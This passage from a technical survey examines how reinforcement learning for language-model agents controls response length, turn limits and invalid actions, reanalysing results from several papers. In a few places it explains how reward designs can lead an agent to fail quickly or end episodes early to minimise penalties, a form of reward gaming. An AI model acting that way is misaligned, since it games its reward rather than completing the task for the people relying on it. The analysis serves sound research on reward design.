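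More generally, let $\bar f$ be the average of the bracketed term over the group. Without the factor $p_q$ in the penalty, the mean reward is $p_q-\alpha\bar f$, so a short failure gets a positive advantage whenever the success rate $p_q$ is below $\alpha\bar f$, which is most likely on hard tasks. With the factor, the mean is $p_q(1-\alpha\bar f)$, which can't be negative if $\alpha$ is below 1. A short failure then never gets a positive advantage, although training still discourages it less than a long one.

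Penalising only successes removes this difference between failures. The penalty also has no effect when a group contains only one success, as in the last column, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in reward.

The Nanbeige model became more accurate and used fewer tokens over reinforcement learning as a whole, but the length penalty may explain little of this. In an earlier stage, the developers used a reward model that favoured correct, properly finished answers and discouraged repetition. During that stage, average output on PinchBench-V2, a set of everyday assistant tasks, fell from 20,515 to 11,808 tokens, while accuracy rose from 55.9% to 75.5%. Some of the excess length came from loops and from failing to stop, which training could remove without penalising length.

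### Why a penalty can hurt on hard questions

*Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that has no explicit reward for brevity with a length penalty that is stronger on easier questions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to answer questions by searching documents and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents.

| Training method | Success | Turns | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
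|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 29.50% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| With length penalty | 22.58% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
| With distillation, forward KL | 30.72% | 5.24 | 2,706 | 4,252 |
| With distillation, reverse KL | 29.60% | 4.93 | 2,147 | 4,035 |
| With distillation, reverse KL on sampled tokens | 31.65% | 5.66 | 2,715 | 4,140 |

The penalty and forward-KL distillation cut token use on easy questions to almost exactly the same level. On hard questions, the penalty removed another 640 tokens, while distillation added about 190. The penalised agent had a lower success rate, probably because it gave up too early on questions that needed more searching. The distillation variants beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 2.2 points, but the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that they saved tokens without visibly hurting performance.

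The method starts from a gap in GRPO. Once every attempt at an easy question succeeds, all the advantages are zero and nothing in the reward keeps the answers short. Updates from hard questions still change the shared weights, so answers to easy questions can get longer as a side effect. Wan and colleagues fill the gap in three steps:

1. After sampling a group, check whether every response is correct.
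2. If any response is wrong, apply the usual reinforcement-learning update.
3. If all are correct, train the model to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token.

The teacher is a running average of the model's own recent weights, $\bar\theta_k=\beta\bar\theta_{k-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_k$. With $\beta=0.84$, the influence of an old version halves about every four updates. The teacher therefore lags slightly behind the model, which slows any drift in how the model answers questions it can already solve. The variants differ in how they measure disagreement between the teacher and the model. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's probabilities, reverse KL weights it by the model's, and the third variant estimates the reverse KL from the sampled tokens alone.

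Tests on mathematics support both the moving teacher and the strict routing rule. With a teacher frozen at the start of training and a fixed list of easy problems, accuracy fell to 30.4%, compared with 42.9% for reinforcement learning alone. In a separate set of runs, extending distillation to groups with only six of eight responses correct lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 39.3%. The forward-KL version produced slightly longer responses on average than ordinary training (2,257 tokens against 2,124), because longer answers to hard problems outweighed the savings on easy ones. The method uses more tokens where they help, but it may not reduce the total.

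### Penalising only long successes

The bug-finding agent of Deng and colleagues had a penalty with stricter conditions. A response loses 0.6 only if all of the following are true:

- Its reward is at least 0.9, so it has essentially solved the task.
- It is longer than three quarters of the responses tied for the group's highest reward.
- At least a quarter of the group shares that highest reward.

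If only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it is therefore never penalised for length. A long success also always earns more than a quick guess, because a penalised success keeps a reward of at least 0.3, while the agent can earn only 0.2 by rejecting a faulty program without finding an input that breaks it.

Even this penalty hurt performance when it stayed on throughout training. The median episode first fell from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, and the success rate, meaning the share of faulty programs the agent broke, peaked at 62.3%. The median then fell to 12,900 tokens and the success rate to 59.1%, while the median number of turns dropped from 10 to 7. The early cuts mostly removed wasted time, since fewer episodes timed out. The later cuts seem to have removed useful checks, though the three-point decline comes from a single run and could have another cause.

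The pressure to shorten responses continued partly because the program recalculates the length threshold from the current group at every step. When successful responses get shorter, the threshold falls too, and the longest successes still lose reward. A fixed budget like Nanbeige's penalises only responses that exceed it.

Deng and colleagues responded by alternating phases with and without the penalty. From the same checkpoint, a run with alternating phases had shorter responses and fewer timeouts than one with no penalty, and it avoided a late fall in reward. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* also alternates, to let the model explore longer reasoning during the penalty-free phases. Alternating is a sensible precaution, but the evidence mainly shows that some control is better than none. It doesn't show that alternating works better than a weaker, constant penalty.

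### What should happen to truncated responses?

Giving a reward of 0 to a response cut off at the token limit can discourage sound reasoning. The alternative is to mask the response, leaving its tokens out of the loss as if the environment had written them. Qiying Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that masking truncated responses raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 36% in DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO for mathematics.

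Masking truncated attempts avoids punishing their text, but the program can still either count them as zeros in the group's mean or drop them before computing it. This choice changes how much weight the other attempts get. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, four fail and two are cut off. If the truncated attempts count as zeros, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If they are dropped, each success gets +1.41 and each failure −0.71.

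For an agent, how much of the episode the mask covers also matters. One overlong response on turn 4 may waste that turn without ending the episode. If each turn is a separate training sample, the program can mask turn 4 and keep the rest. If the whole episode is one sample, masking all of it also discards the good turns.

However, masking removes a reason for the agent to stop writing, as leaving out timed-out episodes did for the bug-finding agent. It is therefore most suitable when truncation is rare. A rising share of masked responses suggests that the agent needs another form of length control.

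### Ending the reasoning during generation

A program can avoid truncated actions by stopping the reasoning early and making the model act. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, base this decision on the model's uncertainty about its next token. They combine two measures. One is entropy, $H_t$. The other is a confidence score, $C_t$, which is the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. After scaling both to lie between 0 and 1, the method computes

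$$M_t=\alpha\tilde H_t+(1-\alpha)(1-\tilde C_t)$$

By this formula, a high $M_t$ means high uncertainty. The paper's text describes the opposite relationship, but this doesn't affect the stopping rule, which depends only on how much $M_t$ changes. Once the response has reached a minimum length, the program averages $|M_t-M_{t-1}|$ over a window of recent tokens. If the average falls below a threshold, the program inserts the tags that end the reasoning and begin the action, and the model then writes the action. If the average stays above the threshold, the program inserts the tags when the response reaches a maximum length.

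T²PO applies a similar test to whole turns. It takes the geometric mean of $M_t$ over each response and compares it with the previous turn's value. If the two are nearly equal, it discards the response and samples another from the same situation, up to a fixed number of tries. Wang and colleagues intend this to catch agents that repeat unproductive reasoning.

However, the test does not check whether the turn was unproductive. Walking to the microwave and opening it could both be routine steps with similar uncertainty, so the program might reject the second even though it is correct. Discarding samples also means that the training data no longer come exactly from the policy whose probabilities appear in the importance ratio.

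With Qwen3-4B, the full method raised success over GiGPO from 73.8% to 81.6% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 90.2% on ALFWorld, but the WebShop ablations make it harder to identify the cause of these gains.

| Method on WebShop | Success |
|---|---|
| GiGPO | 73.83% |
| Reward that penalises long responses | 65.87% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning length | 79.21% |
| T²PO with early stopping only | 63.67% |
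| T²PO with turn resampling only | 73.27% |
| T²PO with both | 81.64% |

In the ablations, early stopping alone did 10 points worse than plain GiGPO, and resampling alone did no better, although the paper presents these results as evidence that each part helps. The two parts may work only in combination, perhaps because resampling lets the agent try again after a premature stop. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since the paper reports no spread for the ablations.

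A fixed limit on reasoning achieved about two thirds of T²PO's gain over GiGPO without any uncertainty calculations, so it is the obvious method to try first. The length reward lowered success by 8 points, much as the penalty did on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Charging the agent for each turn

Controlling the length of each response does little to stop an agent from taking too many turns. A designer can subtract a small amount from the reward for each turn, as *RAGEN* does in Sokoban with 0.1 per action. This has a similar risk to a length penalty, because an agent that can end the episode may lose less reward by failing quickly than by continuing to try.

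Suppose a WebShop agent earns 1 for buying the right item and loses 0.05 per turn. If it hasn't found the item yet and ten more turns of searching would give it a 40% chance of success, searching returns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average. Buying the wrong item immediately takes one turn and returns −0.05, so it is the better choice. This problem does not arise in ALFWorld, where a failed attempt lasts until the turn limit and the agent can't reduce its penalty by giving up.

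Discounting the outcome reward is safer because it gives the agent a reason to finish quickly without giving it a reason to quit. With a discount of 0.95 per turn and no other penalty, the same search has an expected return of $0.4\times0.95^{10}=0.24$, while failure returns 0 whenever it happens.

Another option is to penalise only bad turns. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* scores each turn of an agent's episode on criteria such as correct tool calls and new information gained, and penalises recurring mistakes. During this training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the score on a set of tool-use tasks rose from 66 to a peak of 71. The training also rewarded task completion, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the turn scores.

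### How many turns should an episode allow?

A turn limit affects both what the agent can do and what it can learn. If the limit is too low, the program records a failure for an attempt that would have succeeded with more turns. An agent that is making no progress can fill the batch with long, uninformative episodes if the limit is too high.

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied the turn limit on their four-command TextWorld quests. With limits of 6, 8, 12 and 16 turns, the success rate was 55%, 73%, 80% and 88%. They describe performance as saturating beyond 8 turns, but success rose by another 15 percentage points from 8 to 16, which is unlikely to be noise. On the programming tasks of SWE-Gym, they raised the limit from 10 to 40 tool calls and also allowed a longer context. Success rose from 3% to 22%, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

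Performance does level off over a wider range of turn limits. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns. They used AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated shopping, payment and email apps, and BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls. On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from about 17% at 10 turns to about 60% at 30, counting the best of eight attempts. Limits from 30 to 60 gave similar results, as did limits from 20 to 50 on BFCL. The point at which longer limits stop helping therefore depends on the task, and for TextWorld it may lie beyond the largest limit tested.

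### Growing and adaptive limits

One way to choose a turn limit is to start low and raise it as the agent improves. AgentGym-RL, a training framework that Zhiheng Xi and colleagues published in 2025, raises the limit on a schedule. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers found that agents given many turns from the start fell into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and training soon collapsed. A low early limit keeps attempts short while the agent learns basic skills, and later increases allow longer tasks.

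A schedule follows the training step, however, and keeps raising the limit even if the agent no longer needs more turns. Elastic Horizon sets the limit from the agent's recent successes instead. It stores the lengths of the last 100 successful episodes and finds the length $P_{90}$ that 90% of them did not exceed. After each training step, it moves the limit $K$ towards a target ten turns above that length:

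$$K_{\text{new}}=0.9\,K+0.1\,(P_{90}+10)$$

Suppose the limit is 50 turns and $P_{90}$ is 18. The target is 28, so the limit falls to 47.8 after one step and to about 36 after ten if $P_{90}$ stays the same. If the limit starts low, it can grow by at most one turn per step, because no recorded success can be longer than the limit allowed.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with fixed limits, the steady increase of AgentGym-RL, and a schedule called TTI, which raises the limit in larger stages. These are average success rates over eight attempts:

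| Turn limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| TTI, from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| AgentGym-RL schedule, from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

The AgentGym-RL schedule beat both fixed limits in every column, and Elastic Horizon did better still. On AppWorld with the larger model, Elastic Horizon also used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step than the fixed limit of 50.

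The main comparison omits the most useful baseline, a fixed limit of about 30, which lies on the plateau for both benchmarks. Elastic Horizon scored 56.9% on AppWorld with the smaller model, measured by the best of eight attempts, while a fixed limit of 30 scored about 60% in the earlier experiment. These figures may not be comparable, since a limit of 50 lies on the same plateau but scored only 49.2% in the main comparison. Still, the results don't establish that an adaptive limit beats a well-chosen fixed one. The adaptive limit's practical advantage is that it doesn't require a search for a good limit first.

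The method also involves manual choices. The limit settles where $K=P_{90}+10$, so the choice of ten extra turns partly determines the result. Tasks that need far more turns than the current limit are missing from the record of successes.

### Training under many different limits

Zhu and colleagues instead wanted to keep agents effective when users allow fewer turns than training did. Their method, BudgetMix, draws a new turn limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the maximum in steps of 10%. Attempts in a group share a limit so that they can be compared fairly. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns left. An unfinished attempt gets a reward of 0, and the reward is otherwise unchanged.

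With a small limit, the agent can't rely on repairing a careless start. With a large one, it can still learn to recover from errors. These are the results for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, where a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds:

| Task and turns allowed in the test | Untrained | Trained with full limit | Trained with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
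| FrozenLake, 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL, 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries, 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Database queries, 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Across two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix scored an average of 7.5 points higher than full-limit training when agents had a quarter of the turns, and about 1.3 points higher when they had all of them. On DeepCoder-MT, the average score of single steps fell during ordinary training but stayed level or rose slightly with BudgetMix. BudgetMix allows an average of 55% of the maximum number of turns, so data collection should take less computation. The tests used the same prompts with a countdown, so they don't show how well the agents would do if a limit cut them off without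 warning.

Training with short episodes can help an agent use more steps than it saw in training. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) trained models to revise their own answers one step at a time, often starting from answers saved earlier in training. In mathematics, these starting points had been through fewer than two revisions on average, but on most test sets the trained model kept making net corrections through 16 revisions. The effect was small. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points over the 16 revisions, compared with 1.1 points for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

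## Why do agents take invalid actions, and what reduces them?

An agent can waste most of its turn limit on invalid actions. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, print the record of an ALFWorld agent that had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent picked up the mug on its third turn, then kept trying to go to the place where it already was. ALFWorld replied "Nothing happens" on 31 of the 50 turns. The prompt listed the available commands every time, and the list did not include the one the agent kept repeating.

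### Four ways to waste a turn

Papers use "invalid action" for several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Example in ALFWorld | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The response hits its token limit before the agent has written an action | The program finds no command to send |
| Unknown command | "grab the egg" | The game expects "take egg 1 from countertop 2" |
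| Unmet precondition | "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" with empty hands | The game understands the command, but the agent has to be holding the egg |
| Repeated action | "examine countertop 1" again, when nothing has changed | The command works but returns text that the agent has already read |

A repeated action may also be invalid, as in the mug episode.

Format errors and unknown commands show that the agent has not learned the interface. Unmet preconditions usually mean the agent has lost track of its situation, which happens easily when each observation covers only one location. Dupty and colleagues attribute the loops to the same mismatch between what the agent believes and what is true.

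The prompt makes loops worse. If it includes the last two turns and the same command has failed three times in a row, the current observation and both remembered ones are "Nothing happens". The next prompt differs only in the step number, so the agent will probably write the same command again. If it does so with probability 0.9 each time, it will give the command ten times in a row on average.

### What is the rate a share of?

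In the successful egg episode, all ten commands were valid, whereas 31 of the 50 turns in the mug episode were invalid. Across both episodes, 52% of turns were invalid (31 of 60). The average of the two episodes' rates, 0% and 62%, is 31%, and 50% of episodes had at least one invalid action. Long failures have the most weight in the share of all turns, so that share can fall simply because the agent fails less often.

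The choice can even decide which agent looks better. Dupty and colleagues retrained GiGPO and compared it with an agent that they had trained to avoid repeated observations. Both played the same 128 ALFWorld episodes, and the paper's counts give these rates of unmet preconditions:

| | GiGPO | Repeats penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all actions | 2.0% (37 of 1,883) | 2.6% (41 of 1,584) |
| Average per episode | 0.29 | 0.32 |
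| Episodes with at least one | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Average per episode, leaving out the first | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Share that exactly repeat a failed command | 51% | 24% |

GiGPO looks better than the other agent if we count every violation, but worse if we count only violations that came after the environment had already returned a failure message. The numbers are also small, and a single GiGPO episode accounted for 8 of the 37 violations.

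GiGPO's "go to" commands failed only 1.4% of the time, but they accounted for about half of its violations because they made up 70% of its actions. The other agent was clearly worse at putting objects down, failing on 7.8% of those commands compared with GiGPO's 0.6%.

The invalid actions a program can detect also vary by environment. ALFWorld gives the same reply whenever an action's precondition isn't met, so Dupty and colleagues count those replies and add the responses with no readable action. WebShop ignores a click on something that isn't on the page and shows the page again. For WebShop, they count only malformed responses, which gives rates of 0.14% for GiGPO and 0.09% for their agent. An agent could therefore click on missing buttons for a whole episode and still have a rate of 0%.

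### How do the rates change during training?

Dupty and colleagues recorded every training episode in two PPO runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The runs had the same settings and random seed, except that one penalised repeated observations. Each figure is an average over the ten training steps ending at the step shown.

| | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing happens", no penalty | 45.7% | 44.4% | 31.3% |
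| "Nothing happens", with penalty | 40.2% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Repeated observations, no penalty | 69.6% | 66.1% | 56.9% |
| Repeated observations, with penalty | 63.2% | 51.5% | 40.7% |
| Training success, no penalty | 11.4% | 21.3% | 41.9% |
| Training success, with penalty | 11.4% | 20.7% | 49.3% |

In the ordinary run, failed commands fell from about 21 per episode at step 25 to 12 at step 100. Episodes also became shorter, so the failure rate fell by less than the count. At step 50, the penalised agent had far fewer failed commands than the ordinary one but was no more successful. Its lead in training success came later.

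Format errors follow a different pattern and can return after a model has learned the format. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues tracked the share of correctly formatted responses on ALFWorld under six clipping methods, all starting from a model already trained to imitate successful episodes. Methods with looser clipping learned the format faster than GRPO, but in two of them formatting got worse again at around step 130, when training collapsed.

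Without such a start, format errors can last longer. After 100 steps, Dupty and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent averaged 37.9 turns per test episode but only 33.8 executed actions. The other turns, about four per episode, probably contained no readable command. For the penalised agent, the gap was 0.7 turns.

### Does it help to list the available commands?

Given a list of commands, an agent can choose and copy one instead of composing it. This should remove most unknown commands. It should also reduce commands whose preconditions aren't met, because ALFWorld's list contains exactly the commands that will work at that moment.

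The list therefore reveals part of the hidden state. The command "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" appears on it only when the agent can heat the egg, which may be why the model in the egg episode gave the right command despite losing track of the egg. An agent that reads the list carefully can skip some of the tracking that the task is supposed to test.

But many agents do not reliably follow the list. The PPO runs above included it in every prompt, and at step 25 more than 40% of turns still ended in "Nothing happens".

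Wang and Ammanabrolu leave the list out. Their agent first learned by imitation, and PPO then raised its success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks by 27 points to 74%, so an agent can learn the commands without a list. It is harder to say how much the list helps, because neither they nor Dupty and colleagues trained the same agent with and without one, and the two studies differ in models, prompts and demonstrations, which makes comparing them unreliable.

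### Starting from demonstrations

A *warm start* is supervised training before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded episodes. For *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models in the training environments and kept only the high-scoring episodes as demonstrations. Imitating these episodes teaches the agent the tags and command wording directly, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

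They then added a format penalty and a KL penalty to the warm start. On ALFWorld, the warm start raised GRPO's success rate by 20.71 percentage points, the format penalty by another 7.34, and the KL penalty by another 18.10. If the final result is the GRPO baseline they report elsewhere at 62.36%, GRPO without any of the three succeeded about 16% of the time.

The format penalty came after the warm start, which had probably already removed many format errors, so the penalty might have added more on its own. The KL penalty, which does not check format, may have helped by keeping the model close to the behaviour it had just learned from the demonstrations. These gains are in success, so they don't show how much each measure reduced invalid actions.

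Wang and Ammanabrolu asked how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, assuming one demonstration uses as much of the budget as ten practice episodes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on small TextWorld quests and also tested it on larger ones.

| Demonstrations | PPO episodes | Small quests before PPO | Small quests, final | Larger quests, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
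| 0 | 1,000 | 17% | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

The paper recommends 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes. The case for that split is weak, because 100 demonstrations alone scored ten points higher on small quests and only four points lower on larger ones. Each figure comes from about 100 test games, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The drop to 35% with 80 demonstrations also suggests that these results are unstable.

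The case for using some demonstrations is much stronger. Even after 5,000 episodes, PPO without demonstrations reached only 12% on the larger quests, although it reached 88% on the small ones. The demonstrations were perfect solutions, which TextWorld supplies for every game but most real environments do not.

Demonstrations also have to come from the environment where the agent will be trained with reinforcement learning. When Wang and Ammanabrolu used ALFWorld demonstrations to prepare an agent for TextWorld, or the reverse, reinforcement learning quickly collapsed. They suspect that habits learned in one environment conflicted with the rules of the other.

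### How a small penalty becomes the whole signal

*ARLArena* subtracts a format penalty of 0.1 when a tag is missing, tags are wrongly nested, or text appears outside the tags. GiGPO also subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action, and it gives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues use the same three values for ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld.

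The penalty for an invalid action is one hundredth of the reward for a success, and an ALFWorld episode has at most 50 turns, so the penalties in one episode can't cancel a success. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can make even this small penalty very large.

In the earlier case of eight failed attempts, four of which carry a penalty of 0.1, the mean reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are therefore $(0+0.05)/0.05=+1$ and $(-0.1+0.05)/0.05=-1$, and a penalty of 0.001 would give the same result. Other groups of eight, with a reward of 10 for success, come out differently:

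| Group of eight attempts | Failure without penalty | Failure with penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, four penalised | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| All fail, one penalised | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| Two succeed, three of the six failures penalised | −0.57 | −0.59 | 0.02 |

The penalty has almost 90 times as much effect in the first group as in the last. Early in training, most groups contain only failures, so the agent gets a strong training signal about formatting before it learns much about the task.

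Penalizing invalid actions can also reinforce bad plans. If a failed attempt gets a positive advantage for being well formatted, its bad plan is reinforced too, because the advantage applies to everything in the trajectory. For example, an agent that types "inventory" for 50 turns takes no invalid actions, so it gets the highest advantage in a group of failed attempts.

GiGPO's step advantages can penalise the invalid turn more precisely. Suppose two failed attempts pass through the same state, only one gives an invalid command there, and neither is penalised later. The return from that state is −0.1 for the attempt with the invalid command and 0 for the other, so the invalid turn gets a negative step advantage.

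A penalty can only cover invalid actions that the program detects. The program can find a missing tag by reading the response, but to find an unmet precondition it has to check the environment's reply or list of commands. Two papers that report an "invalid-action penalty" may therefore be penalising different errors.

#### What happens without the failed groups

Some methods discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and sample new ones. This *dynamic filtering* saves updates on groups with no information about success, but it also discards the lesson in formatting. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues added it to GRPO and GiGPO:

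| Success | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| GRPO with filtering | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% |
| GiGPO | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| GiGPO with filtering | 60.6% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

They argue that filtering hurts GRPO because it removes most of what GRPO learns about format, while GiGPO's more varied advantages keep the format stable. Their plots of correctly formatted responses and the WebShop results support this. The ALFWorld results do not, because GiGPO lost 20 points there with filtering and GRPO lost only 13. Losing the format signal may be part of the explanation, but something else must have hurt GiGPO on ALFWorld.

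### Making invalid actions impossible

A program can also prevent the agent from writing an invalid command at all. *Constrained output* sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero before the model chooses the next one. *Action masking* does this for whole commands and leaves only those that the environment will accept. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of acceptable commands, the agent chooses from

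$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A}\pi(a')}\quad\text{for } a\in\mathcal A$$

and every other command has probability zero. GLAM, the 2023 method that scored commands on a fixed list, worked in a similar way. T²PO constrains only the format when it inserts the tags that end the reasoning and begin the action.

The optimiser has to use the same mask as the sampler. Suppose the acceptable commands have a total probability of 0.6 and opening the fridge has 0.3. With the mask, the agent opens the fridge with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the training code then computes the probability without the mask, it gets 0.3, so the importance ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 before the first update. If we treat the command as a single token, PPO would clip any update that makes the command less likely, as though the policy had already moved too far.

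A mask also keeps the agent from trying forbidden commands, so the agent never learns to avoid them, which matters if the mask is unavailable later. A household game can list every command that will work, but nobody can list every useful command for a Linux terminal, so a program there can enforce little more than the tags.

Even a perfect mask allows actions that are valid but useless. Dupty and colleagues show an agent that walks back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until its turns run out. The studies in this section do not compare training with and without a mask, so we cannot tell from them how masking during training affects the final agent.

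### Charging for observations the agent has already seen

Dupty and colleagues penalise actions that return text the agent has already read, as loops and failed commands do. The program keeps a set of all observations in the current episode. If an action returns an observation that exactly matches one in the set, the agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success. Otherwise, the program adds the observation to the set, and the agent gains nothing.

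Leaving out a bonus for new observations is deliberate. An agent that earned reward for novelty could collect it by wandering around the house, while here the best it can do is avoid a loss. For an episode with success reward $R$ and $D$ repeated observations, the total without discounting is

$$R\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{success}]-\frac{D}{40}R$$

A success with 40 repeats is therefore worth 0, the same as a failure with none. Dupty and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. A penalty of 1/10 destabilised training, and one of 1/100 did no better than no penalty.

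#### What the penalty assumes

The method teaches preconditions indirectly, without checking whether a command was valid. This depends on every failed command returning the same text and leaving the state of the environment unchanged.

In ALFWorld, the first "Nothing happens" in an episode doesn't reduce the reward, because the text is new, so the agent can try a command it is unsure about. After that, any failed command repeats the text and reduces the reward by 1/40, even if the agent has never tried that command. In WebShop, even the first ignored click reduces the reward, because it returns the current page again.

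These assumptions are less safe in other environments. In AppWorld, a failed call can return a Python error message, which often differs with the mistake, so an agent could make a new mistake every turn without ever repeating an observation. Terminal commands can also fail after they have already changed some files.

#### How well it works

The paper's main comparison with GiGPO shows large reductions:

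| | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, penalty | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per episode | 32.27 | 22.02 | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Invalid actions | 4.08% | 2.79% | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| Repeated actions | 45.31% | 11.53% | 43.25% | 40.83% |

An action counts as repeated here if either the command or the resulting observation appeared earlier in the episode. If the ALFWorld rates are shares of all turns, the number of invalid actions per episode fell by 53%, from about 1.3 to 0.6, compared with a 32% fall in the invalid-action rate.

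These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's more detailed comparison on 128 episodes, where GiGPO's episodes averaged only 14.7 turns and the penalised agent's 12.5. GiGPO met preconditions slightly more often than the penalised agent (98.0% against 97.4%), but more of its observations were repeats (16.7% against 8.7%). The definitions differ somewhat between the two comparisons, but that can't explain why GiGPO's episodes were twice as long in one as in the other. The reduction in repeats is the safer finding because it appears in both. The claim that the penalty teaches a fully trained agent to take fewer invalid actions is doubtful.

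The two PPO runs with identical settings are better evidence about the penalty itself. After 100 training steps, Dupty and colleagues tested both agents on 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones.

| | No penalty, familiar | No penalty, new | Penalty, familiar | Penalty, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 34.4% | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| Preconditions met | 68.0% | 67.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
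| Violations per episode, leaving out the first | 9.87 | 10.12 | 4.65 | 5.09 |
| Next action valid after a violation | 47.2% | 50.8% | 59.9% | 64.2% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 61.8% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Different locations per episode | 4.68 | 4.87 | 6.17 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 64.8% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test episodes, but they could partly reflect luck in training, because there was only one run of each kind. Both runs also stopped while success was still rising. These results and the comparison to GiGPO suggest that the penalty helps an agent learn preconditions faster, and that an agent trained well by another method may eventually learn them too.

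The headline success rates also need careful reading, because Dupty and colleagues trained for 300 steps but copied the PPO baselines from earlier work that trained for 150. With the penalty, PPO reached 94.0% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on WebShop, compared with 54.4% and 51.5% for ordinary PPO. In the comparison with the retrained GiGPO, which used one trained model of each kind, the lead on ALFWorld was 95.3% to 89.1% in familiar rooms and 94.5% to 82.8% in new ones.

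#### When going back is necessary

Some useful actions return text the agent has already seen. In the egg episode, the agent looked at the first countertop, left to find and heat the egg, and then came back to put it down. Nothing on that countertop had changed, so the ninth turn would have incurred a penalty of 1/40 of the success reward, although it was a sensible way to finish. A single 2.5% penalty is small. But in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues note that ALFWorld tasks inherently require agents to revisit identical states, and a longer task could require many more such visits.

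The same text can also hide real progress. The description of a closed microwave is the same whether the agent arrives empty-handed or with the egg. Dupty and colleagues point out that exact matching never penalises a new observation, but it can penalise a new situation whose text matches an earlier one.

Exact matching can also miss repeated pages when irrelevant text changes. A page with a clock or a changing advertisement is different on every visit, so the penalty would never apply. Matching by similarity could catch these cases, but it requires a similarity threshold, and one set too low could penalize an agent for opening two nearly identical product pages.

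WebShop may already show this limit. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues examined failed shopping episodes by GPT-4o and found long runs of clicks on "next". Each click brings up a new page of results, so it counts as a repeated action but isn't penalized. Going back to the results after inspecting a product is penalized, even if comparing products is the right thing to do. This could explain why the penalty hardly changed the share of repeated actions on WebShop.

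#### Could the agent learn to do less?

The penalty for invalid actions is not a difference of potentials, so the reward-shaping theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An agent might avoid penalties by acting too cautiously or by ending the episode early.

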